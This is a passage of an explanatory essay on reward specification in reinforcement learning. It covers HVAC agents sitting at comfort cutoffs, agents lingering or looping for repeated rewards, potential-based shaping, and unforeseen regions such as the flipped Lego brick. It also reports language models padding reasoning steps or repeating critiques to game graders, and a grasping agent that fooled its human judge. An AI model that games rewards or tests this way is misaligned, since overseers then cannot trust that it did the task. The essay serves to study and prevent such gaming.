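Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, show most clearly where such an agent settles. They simulated a year in a data centre with temperature limits of 18 and 27 °C, and compared learned controllers with a hand-written one. The hand-written controller was outside the limits only 0.003% of the time. The best learned controller used the TD3 algorithm.

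| Climate | Power saved by TD3 | Time outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 6.3% | 14.9% |
| Mixed | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Cool | 5.5% | 29.9% |

A data centre mainly needs cooling, so it uses the least energy at the warm edge of the allowed temperature range. In the hot climate, TD3 kept temperatures closer to the 27 °C limit than the hand-written rules did. Temperatures under TD3 exceeded the limit by less than 0.7 °C and never fell below 18 °C. Manjavacas and colleagues plot these temperatures without stating an average. They interpret the behaviour as accepting more risk to comfort in order to save energy.

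The reported figures also show how much TD3 gained by going outside the temperature limits. The hand-written controller almost never incurred a temperature penalty, so its score of −1.282 at 25,638 watts implies a power penalty of 0.00005 points per watt. At that rate, TD3's saving of 1.6 kilowatts raised its score by 0.081 points, while all its time outside the limits lowered it by about 0.015. An agent that stayed strictly inside the limits would have given up this net gain.

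An agent may also break the limits without making such a trade. In the same hot data centre, a controller trained with another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), was outside the limits 13.2% of the time and saved less than 1% of the power. In a simulated office, no learned controller earned a higher reward than the hand-written rules in any climate. In the mixed climate, SAC used 7% less power than the rules, but the office was outside the band 33% of the time, against 28% for the rules, and was up to 2.4 °C too cold. Manjavacas and colleagues attributed this to the agent's difficulty adapting when the band moved for the summer.

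The choice of algorithm mattered even more in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026), which simulated eight small houses in Morocco with a linear penalty for temperatures outside 20 to 26 °C. Over a year, SAC used 27.6% less energy than a rule-based controller, and at least one house was outside that range 37.8% of the time. PPO used only 2.4% less energy, with at least one house outside the range 15.4% of the time. The rule-based controller had the highest figure, with at least one house outside the range 46.6% of the time.

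Ziadi and colleagues describe SAC as exploring near the comfort limits. They give no average temperature, but their totals suggest that it went well beyond those limits. The median house under SAC accumulated 4,513 degree-hours outside the comfort band (degrees outside multiplied by hours spent there). No house can have been outside the band for more than 37.8% of the year, so the median house was outside by an average of at least 1.4 °C during those hours. For the most crowded house, the average was at least 3.2 °C. Both algorithms learned from the same form of reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why one stayed so much closer to the band.

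An agent may also save energy because it hasn't finished learning. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic et al., 2022) compared ordinary agents with agents that had to follow simple rules, such as turning the heating off in an overheated room. Over three winter days in a simulated bedroom, an ordinary agent used 5.03 kWh and accumulated 1.28 degree-hours outside the band, while the best rule-following agent used 5.46 kWh and accumulated 0.65. The ordinary agent earned the lower reward, −0.68 against −0.60, so leaving the band was a mistake even under the reward function as written. The paper shows the temperatures at which the agents settled only in a plot.

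### Raising the price of leaving the band

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and a comfort band that narrows when people are at home. The controllers aimed to minimize the cost of electricity plus a penalty of w for each degree outside the band. Some controllers were learned, and others were planners with a 24-hour horizon.

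At the lowest weights, the highest-scoring policy was not to heat at all. Over a two-week test, this produced 2,390 degree-hours outside the band, which means the temperature was outside it by an average of 7 °C. Controllers started heating once the penalty for leaving the band exceeded the saving from not heating. The planner reached this point somewhere between w = 0.07 and w = 0.107, and the learned controllers reached it at lower weights. The planner probably needs a higher weight because its floor heating stores warmth, so part of the benefit arrives after its 24-hour planning horizon.

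Between about 0.05 and 0.4, the weight had a large effect on energy use. Beyond that, each further reduction in discomfort became much more expensive, as these two-week averages show:

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Degree-hours outside |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional thermostat control | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Planner, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Planner, w = 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learned (SAC), w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
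| Learned (SAC), w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

At w = 2, the planner saved about 14% of the energy and the learned controller about 16%, both with far less discomfort than the conventional control. A good part of this advantage comes from foresight. The conventional controller targets 0.2 °C above the lower limit but has no advance information about when the limit will rise, and half its discomfort occurred in the two hours after a change.

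In theory, a planner with a perfect model should stop responding to the weight once the penalty exceeds the saving, and the planner nearly did. Its energy use changed by 0.7% between w = 100 and w = 1,000. The learned controller's energy use rose by 47% between w = 2 and w = 100. The formula for a noisy agent at a kink predicts this rise, since a higher L allows less time outside and so requires a wider margin. The planner had exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat from people and appliances, while the learned controller had only partial weather forecasts and no forecasts of indoor heat, so it faced more uncertainty and needed to stay further from the edge. Liebeskind and colleagues do not report average temperatures, though, so the extra energy use could also reflect poorer learning at steep penalties.

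No controller kept the band perfectly at any weight. The house sometimes started outside it, and the heat pump could not cool.

### When the edge is where the designer wants the agent

Building engineers often want the temperature to stay near a limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a "zero energy band", a temperature range in which the system neither heats nor cools. If the occupants are equally comfortable anywhere between 20 and 26 °C, a house at 20.1 °C in winter is a success, and heating it to 23 °C would waste energy.

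In the data centre, the limits exist to protect equipment, and Manjavacas and colleagues suggest a more conservative controller for buildings that must always stay in range. Exceeding 27 °C by 0.7 °C is harmless if that limit is a recommendation with a safety margin, but if equipment fails at 27.5 °C, the same policy is a cutoff exploit, even though the reward and the temperatures are identical.

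Stopping just past a cutoff also turns small measurement errors into failures. The cabin reward of Brusey and colleagues assumed one level of clothing and ignored humidity. An error of half a degree in either direction makes no difference to a passenger at 24 °C, but at 23.1 °C it can leave the passenger cold while the agent gets full reward. The safety-margin formula doesn't protect against these errors, because it covers only the noise that affects the reward during training.

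Safety proofs can also require a margin that earns the agent no extra reward. Ziadi and colleagues retrained their PPO agent with 99% of the weight on comfort, and every house then stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year. Their safety theorem requires recorded temperatures to be about 1 °C inside both limits, but they report only that temperatures stayed within the band.

It helps the designer to ask whether moving further into the region should earn more reward. If it should, as with a following distance meant to prevent collisions, the flat reward leaves out the benefit of moving further. This is harder to judge when an algorithm inferred the cutoff, as with the altitude of 50 in the jet's reward tree.

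## Staying in a paying region and crossing a cutoff repeatedly

The safety margin describes where an agent settles once it has chosen a region. On a longer task, the agent also chooses how long to stay in each region and how often to cross between them. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so the wrong behaviour can earn the highest total even when the designer has ranked every situation correctly.

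### When staying earns more than finishing

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.25 points for each step it spends on the customer's street, and 1 point for handing over the parcel, which ends the episode. The ranking is right, since delivering earns four times as much as a step of waiting. But with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth

0.25 + 0.25 · 0.99 + 0.25 · 0.99² + … = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

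Delivering at once is worth 1 and never delivering is worth 25, so the best policy is never to deliver. An agent will stay in a region that gives a reward of q per step unless finishing gives more than q/(1 − γ). The designer could raise the finishing reward above 25, but that threshold depends on the discount factor, and would be 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.999. A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. In a 200-step episode without discounting, the robot does best by waiting for 199 steps and delivering on the last one.

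The problem arises because delivery ends the episode. If the robot kept earning 1 point per step after the delivery, delivering would be worth 100. Negative rewards reverse the effect. If the robot loses 0.25 points for every step on the street, waiting forever is worth −25, so a robot that cannot find the house does better by crashing if a crash ends the episode with a penalty of only 10.

An agent can also linger when nothing ends the episode. The car behind the slow lorry earns 0.2 points a second. If overtaking earns −1 point a second for n seconds and 1 point a second from then on, it gives a higher return than staying only when γⁿ is greater than 0.6, where γ is the discount factor per second. With γ = 0.99, the car overtakes if the manoeuvre takes up to 50 seconds, and with γ = 0.9, up to 4 seconds. Agents trained on rewards learned from people can also linger, as a maze agent did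 when it stopped short of the food.

### How experts write reward tables

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people write a reward with four regions. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course that covered it. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

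The task, Hungry Thirsty, puts an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance on each step. Participants set one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these values:

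| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy for this table is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the participant's reasoning sounds sensible. The participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger.

A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the 4 × 4 grid, the food is nine steps from the water. On a successful trip, the agent earns about 2.7 points on the way to the food and 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 per step for drinking. The agent would also get thirsty before reaching the food on about six trips in ten.

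Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, 14 passed, so 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout.

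The participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% judged how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of these participants warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. The same participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

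The study also found that people fit rewards to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that gave at least four more steps without hunger per episode, averaged over training, with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 such steps per episode under one of these algorithms but submitted one that gave 0.2. Booth and colleagues did not test the rewards with the participants' own algorithms, so some of the 15 may have chosen the best reward for the algorithm they had.

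The discount factor also mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number table and ranked the tables by how well the agents did. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical. The scores cover all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learned as well as its final behavior.

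All this evidence comes from a single toy task, and most of the participants were students. The remedy it suggests, comparing whole courses of behaviour instead of single states, has had one small test. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours in Hungry Thirsty matched a person's ranking. With the score, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that produced good policies. Writing a reward still took work even with the score's help, and participants in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) who had to tune eight reward weights went through about 40 versions.

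### Payment for each entry

Suppose an agent earns 1 point each time it enters a region and nothing for staying there. Over 100 steps, an agent that enters and stays earns 1 point, while one that enters and leaves on alternate steps earns 50.

The reward for staying inside the region can outweigh the bonus for entering it. If each step inside earns R more than a step outside, leaving for k steps and re-entering increases the agent's total reward only if the bonus exceeds k · R. For the car at 25 m/s or more, R is 2 points a second. With a 3-point bonus for reopening the gap, the car would gain by letting the gap drop below two seconds if it could recover within one second. If each dip lasted two seconds, the bonus would have to exceed 4 points.

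In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on every lap because part of each circle headed towards the goal.

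In the other famous case, a version of Murphy's football example, a robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the story to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Researchers often trace it further back, to a simulated team that Andre and Teller described in *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999). That paper does not mention vibrating, though, and the team's scoring system would have discouraged it. A team could gain at most a hundredth of a point per player for kicking the ball, compared with a full point for a goal. Each item in the scoring system outweighed all the lesser ones combined, so touching the ball hardly mattered once a team had learned to score.

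Language models can also collect repeated rewards. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct answer plus a score for each reasoning step. A second model scored the steps and gave nearly all of them positive scores, so the trained model learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it listed steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total was 146 points. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

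*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same pattern of rising reward, repetitive text and falling accuracy. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes this to summing step scores and uses the lowest score instead, so an extra step can never raise the overall score. Some driving rewards include a bonus for every car overtaken, which also encourages repetition.

### Paying for changes in potential

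The obvious fix for the bicycle is to subtract as many points for riding away from the goal as the agent earns for riding towards it. Klassen gives an example in which every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If each backward move also loses 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus.

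Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map. An agent earns points by climbing and loses them by descending, and a round trip returns it to its starting height.

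To see what this does to the return, add up the extra payments along any path, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same cancellation happens at every later state, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't control where it starts, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

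The designer can use the values of the regions as potentials. For the car, that means −1 when it is too close and 1 when it is fast with a long enough gap. With γ = 0.99 and one payment a second, the extra rewards are:

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Stays too close | 0.01 |
| Drops back into the fast region | 1.99 |
| Stays in the fast region | −0.01 |
| Closes in again | −1.99 |

A car that drops back and closes in again over two seconds gets 1.99 − 0.99 × 1.99 = 0.0199 points. A car that stays too close for those two seconds gets 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 points, so the loop gets no more than staying too close. Without discounting, both totals are zero.

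Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the original reward. Muslimani and colleagues add that shaping preserves the ranking of two courses of behaviour only if both start from the same distribution of states, because otherwise −Φ(s₀) differs between them.

Gao and colleagues repair their step scores in a similar way. One fix uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so most of the scores cancel and padding can't raise the total indefinitely. Another subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses points. Both made training more stable.

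### What a potential leaves unfixed

Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so it doesn't correct mistakes in the original reward. Suppose the delivery robot's street has a potential of 0.25 and the end of the episode has a potential of zero. The robot still waits, because waiting forever is now worth 24.75 instead of 25, and delivering is worth 0.75 instead of 1. The agent in Hungry Thirsty would still drink forever, and the car would still follow at just over two seconds, because the region values are wrong.

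The potential at the end of an episode needs care. If the designer gave the delivered state a potential of 30, delivering would be worth 1 + 0.99 × 30 − 0.25, or about 30, and the robot would deliver. But this is equivalent to a larger finishing reward. A nonzero final potential can also be harmful: if a crash ends the episode and the designer forgets to set the potential to zero there, a robot that crashes in a high-potential region keeps the points.

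Potentials also can't replace the original reward. With discounting, an agent that received only the extra reward from the potential would get a return of −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Shaping can help an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead. The planner with a three-second horizon, described earlier, scored every plan at −3 because none reached the two-second cutoff. If the potential is the gap in seconds and there is no discounting, shaping adds the change in the gap to each plan's score. Holding 25 m/s leaves the gap at 0.8 seconds, so the score stays at −3. Slowing to 20 m/s widens the gap to 1.75 seconds and raises the score to −2.05, so the planner drops back. A potential that was constant inside each region would give both plans the same score.

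Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that stores an estimate of how much reward each action will bring makes the same updates if the designer removes the shaping rewards and adds the potential to its starting estimates instead. The worse the potential, the further those starting estimates are from the true values and the more the learner has to correct.

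The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent may never find. In a grid-world test in *RECREG* (2026), automatically generated potentials made one algorithm slightly unstable, and it settled on a worse policy. A second algorithm ended up with the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that potentials barely sped up learning for a running humanoid, but made the results depend less on the size of the extra rewards.

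### Two-level cutoffs and one-time payments

A designer who wants to keep an entry bonus can make each loop longer by using a two-level cutoff, which engineers call hysteresis. The rule switches on at one value and off at a lower one. For example, the car might earn its bonus when the gap rises above 2.2 seconds and become eligible for another only after the gap falls below 1.8 seconds.

Replacing a single cutoff with two separate levels works well against accidental crossings. Suppose an agent aims exactly at a single cutoff and independent noise moves it at each step. It lands on each side half the time and collects about 25 entry bonuses in 100 steps. If one level is instead two noise widths above its aim and the other two below, each takes about 44 steps to reach by chance, so the agent collects about one bonus in 100 steps.

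Using two levels works less well against an agent that crosses on purpose. The agent must cover the distance between the levels twice in each loop. If it loses k reward per unit moved and the levels are w apart, each loop loses 2kw, and looping remains worthwhile whenever the bonus exceeds that plus any other reward lost on the way. Widening the band increases the loss but creates another problem if the region's ordinary reward also uses the two levels. A car that has once reached a gap of 2.2 seconds can shorten it to just above 1.8 and keep its full reward, so the lower level has to be an acceptable place to stay.

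Two-level cutoffs also make the reward depend on the past. At a gap of 2.0 seconds, the car may be inside or outside the region, depending on which level it crossed last. The agent has to observe which, or situations that look identical to it will earn different rewards. A person reading the rule needs the same information, so the rule loses some of the simplicity that made cutoffs attractive.

Rewarding only the first entry removes the loop. It would also stop the robot from waiting in the street, since a single reward of 0.25 for getting there is less than the 1 point for delivering. But the agent again needs memory, this time of what it has already collected. In one test Klassen describes, an agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the state has to include how many it has so far. Ten flags in a fixed order give 11 possibilities to track, but if the agent could collect them in any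 order, there would be 1,024 possible combinations.

A one-time bonus works well for goals that are events, such as a delivery, but poorly for conditions the agent should maintain. Once a car has collected its bonus for reaching a two-second gap, it gains nothing more from the bonus by keeping the gap or restoring it later, so the designer still needs a reward for maintaining the gap.

With language models, the main difficulty is recognising repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned rewards for critiques resembling human ones learned to repeat the same critique. The developers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps of a calculation to collect partial credit. It sets a 0.3-point penalty for when the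 grader detects a loop that never reaches the right answer. Both fixes depend on the grader detecting the repetition, so a model could still be rewarded twice for the same step by rewording it.

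## Regions the designer did not foresee

The agents described so far mostly collected their reward in situations the designer had in mind, even if they stopped too early or stayed too long. But a region usually contains far more situations than its designer pictured.

### What a box leaves open

The path to a leaf limits only the features it tests. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves, each path has four tests. If the agent's state has 30 features, at least 26 of them can take any value in a given leaf without affecting the reward.

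Many boxes also lack an upper or lower limit on features they do test. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) describe how the cutoffs for one feature divide its values into intervals, with the lowest extending to minus infinity and the highest to infinity. This is why the car could earn its full reward at 216 km/h.

The car's rules also don't exclude the hard shoulder, so the car can use it to overtake. In the earlier example, the car stayed behind a slow lorry because overtaking meant a period at −1. The shoulder is usually empty, and with no car ahead, the measured gap is the sensor's maximum. The car therefore passes the gap test, accelerates past the lorry and earns 1 point a second once it reaches 25 m/s. It could use an empty bus lane in the same way.

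The rules don't test for harsh braking either, and the reward favours it. Braking widens a gap measured in seconds by increasing the distance and lowering the rear car's speed. The car in the earlier example, 20 metres behind another that holds 25 m/s, needs 3.8 seconds to reach a two-second gap if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, it needs 1.4 seconds. By the time each car has accelerated back to 25 m/s, the one that braked hard has lost about 0.3 points and the gentle one about 3. No rule covers the vehicle behind. In another case, a simulated lander crashed under a learned reward that didn't test its speed.

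### The cheapest way out of a penalty

Each condition joined with "and" makes a reward harder to earn, but it also gives the agent another way to escape a penalty. Suppose the designer wants to spare cars in traffic jams, and so penalises only cars that are less than two seconds behind another *and* moving at 15 m/s or more. In traffic moving at 15 m/s, a car one second behind another can escape the penalty by dropping back 15 metres or by slowing down by 0.1 m/s. Slowing down immediately raises its reward from −1 to 0.2 points a second, though it is still following far too closely.

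Say that escaping through condition i means changing that feature by dᵢ, and each unit of change costs kᵢ. If the agent can change each feature separately, then

cost of escape = the smallest of k₁d₁, k₂d₂, k₃d₃, …

Every condition the designer adds to the penalty gives the agent another way to escape it, so adding conditions can make escape easier but never harder. The agent can change whichever feature is easiest, whether or not it matters to the designer. Companies escape rules the same way, as Nvidia did when it lowered one of the two chip features in a US export rule.

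Kantchelian and colleagues calculated the smallest change to an input that makes a fitted ensemble of trees put it in the wrong class. Each tree in the ensemble produces a number, and the sum decides the class. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels.

The two tree ensembles got only 0.20% and 0.25% of the test images wrong, matching the best of the other models. Yet they were the easiest of the seven models to fool on all four measures of change, including the number of pixels changed and the total change in brightness. When the size of the change matters, the smallest change that fools them puts each altered pixel exactly at a cutoff or 0.0001 past it, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

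Training a model to resist one kind of manipulation can make it more vulnerable to others. Kantchelian and colleagues trained another ensemble on more than 11 million misleading images, each with up to 28 altered pixels. It became harder to fool with a few altered pixels than any other model tested, without losing accuracy, but by the other three measures it was easier to fool than the original ensemble.

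*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) changes how a tree chooses its cutoffs, so that they tend to fall where there are few examples. On three small datasets, attackers then had to change an input much more to get it misclassified, measured by the largest change to any one feature. Some of the trees also became more accurate.

Changing the same few features tends to mislead a tree ensemble on many different inputs. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 misleading examples for each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Trying the most commonly changed features first made the search 7.7 times faster on average. An agent that finds a weak feature in one situation can probably use it in many others.

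The comparison with agents has limits. An attacker keeps the change small so that a person still reads the 2 as a 2, while an agent looking for reward has no reason to keep its changes small. But the attacker can set each pixel separately, while a car has to move to widen its gap.

### Defaults, missing values and sensor limits

In the driving example, the designer presumably meant the final "else", worth 0.2 points a second, for a car held up by slow traffic. It also covers a car parked on an empty motorway, which earns 720 points an hour, and a car driving backwards, if the speed reading is negative in reverse gear.

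Missing values raise a similar problem. With no car ahead, the sensor has no distance to report, so the programmer has to choose a placeholder for the gap. If the placeholder is 0, a car alone on the road loses a point every second and can score higher by finding another car to follow. If it is 999, a car passes the gap test whenever its sensor loses track of the vehicle ahead.

Many programming languages have a special "not a number" value that can represent a missing reading, and both "less than 2" and "at least 2" are false for it. The rule list in the first section checks whether the gap is below 2 seconds, so a missing value fails that test and the program moves on to the speed rule. The tree checks whether the gap is at least 2 seconds, so a missing value takes the "no" branch and earns −1. The list and the tree agree on every real gap, but they can give opposite rewards when the reading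 is missing.

Sensor limits also create regions the designer did not foresee. Suppose a radar reports 100 metres for anything further away. An empty road then counts as a four-second gap at 25 m/s, but as less than two seconds above 50 m/s. A rule that penalises gaps under two seconds therefore acts as an accidental speed limit of 180 km/h.

A narrow radar beam is more of a problem. If the car drives near the edge of its lane, the vehicle ahead may fall outside the beam, giving the same reading as an empty road. The agent can then get more reward by choosing where in the lane to drive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

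### The flipped brick

A well-known example of an unforeseen region comes from a robotics study at DeepMind. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The basic reward was 1 for each step with the bricks stacked and 0 otherwise. Because an untrained arm almost never stacks bricks by accident, they added rewards for earlier stages:

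| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

Unlike the delivery robot, this arm earns less by waiting. Holding the brick for a whole attempt earns at most 37.5 points, while stacking it by step 50 earns about 100.

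A smooth variant kept these stages and added two rewards that varied with distance. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the first brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the hand carried that brick towards the second. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each setting. They also tried starting some attempts with the brick already in the hand.

| Reward | Both bricks start on the table | Some attempts start with a brick in the hand |
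|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned to stack |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further | Better |
| All stages plus smooth terms | Learned to stack | Learned to stack faster and more reliably |

Agents trained with flat reward stages stalled because carrying the brick towards the stack didn't change the reward. Better starting points could replace the extra rewards. Every agent learned to stack from the basic reward within a million steps when its attempts began at random points along a trained controller's successful runs.

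Under the staged reward, some agents unexpectedly gripped the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. The grasp condition allowed this because it tested only height. Others held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward began.

The agent's holding on to the brick was probably a failure to learn, since stacking earned more reward. With T steps left and no discounting, holding the brick earns 0.25 · T, while going through n unrewarded steps and then keeping the bricks stacked earns T − n. With 100 steps left, stacking earns more unless it takes 75 or more unrewarded steps.

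Another agent flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues had assumed that a height of 3 cm was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version, the reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. Flipping the brick raised this face, so the agent could get the grasp reward without picking the brick up.

Krakovna's *Specification gaming* describes the agent as rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. A reader asked why, in that case, the agent didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one. A co-author replied that the agent got a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. Extra height earned nothing, so the agent used the easiest way to get past the cutoff.

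The faulty condition tested the height of one face but not the brick's orientation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick, but they warn that it is easy to miss a condition. An arm that held the brick exactly in place and never let go might still meet all three conditions. Popov and colleagues do not report how often agents flipped the brick, so the case shows that a wrong reference point can cause this behaviour but not how likely it is.

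### Searching a fitted tree for its highest value

A fitted tree is also weak where data is sparse, because the algorithm must still give every region a value. An agent trained on such a tree searches for the situations with the highest predicted value. Researchers in business and engineering do the same on purpose when they fit trees to past results and then look for the best new decision.

*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) presents a method for finding the input with the highest prediction from a tree ensemble. For each numerical feature, the method records only which cutoffs the value lies between. Every point in the region with the highest prediction scores the same, so the prediction gives no reason to prefer a typical point to an extreme one.

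The boxes can also far outnumber the data. One of Mišić's ensembles predicts the strength of concrete from eight features and contains 7,851 cutoffs. These could divide the possible recipes into almost 10²⁴ boxes, while the dataset has about a thousand recipes.

Searching for the highest value also favours leaves with little data. Suppose 100 leaves all have a true value of 0, and single observations vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Fifty of the leaves are each valued at the average of 100 observations, and the other fifty at the average of four. The highest value will be about 0.22 in the first group and about 1.12 in the second. An agent choosing among all 100 leaves will therefore nearly always pick one with four observations. It will expect about 1.1 and get 0 on average, which is a form of the winner's curse.

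Mišić's tests on drug design show how far the highest-scoring region of a tree ensemble can be from the data. The tests used 15 datasets of 1,569 to 37,388 molecules each. For each dataset, Mišić fitted an ensemble of 100 trees that predicted a molecule's activity from thousands of structural features, then searched for the combination of features with the highest prediction. The similarity of two molecules can be measured by counting the trees that put both in the same leaf. The best combination shared a leaf with its nearest known molecule in only 11 to 71 of the 100 trees, depending on the dataset.

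Mišić then limited the overlap to a single tree on the dataset where it had been 71 trees, and the predicted activity fell by only about 7%. Mišić treats this as good news because chemists want new molecules. The same result is a warning for a learned reward, since the predicted value barely drops as the agent moves away from everything in the data. Mišić assumed that the model was "beyond suspicion" and did not test the molecules, so it is unknown how wrong the predictions were.

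A weaker search doesn't necessarily stay closer to the data. A simple method that changed one feature at a time found solutions with predicted values 5% to 26% below the best. On the two datasets that Mišić examined more closely, these solutions were even less similar to known molecules than the best ones were.

A random forest, the kind of tree ensemble Mišić used, can't predict an outcome better than the best one in its data, because each prediction is an average of past outcomes. Boosted trees, which add up corrections, lack this guarantee. In a second study, Mišić used models to choose prices for 11 brands of orange juice in 83 shops. Two regression models predicted average profits of almost $900,000 and more than $1.2 million, mostly with prices at the lowest or highest value allowed. The forest predicted just under $300,000, often with prices in between. Its price lists were still unlike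 any the shops had tried, each differing from every past list by at least $3.64, summed over the 11 brands.

### Staying close to the data

Thebelt, Mistry and colleagues (2020), in *ENTMOOT*, add a penalty for moving away from the data, because trees predict well near the data and poorly far from it. Their method looks for the input x with the lowest value of

predicted loss at x + κ · (distance from x to the nearest data point)

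where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Even a tiny κ breaks the tie within the best box in favour of the point closest to the data. A larger κ can make the method reject the best box altogether if it lies too far away.

A test of this used a rover's route, described by 20 numbers, and trees fitted to 200 random routes. Over 30 runs, with κ ranging from 0.5 to 10, the prediction for the chosen route became more accurate as κ grew, but eventually the method returned the best route already in the data instead of finding a new one.

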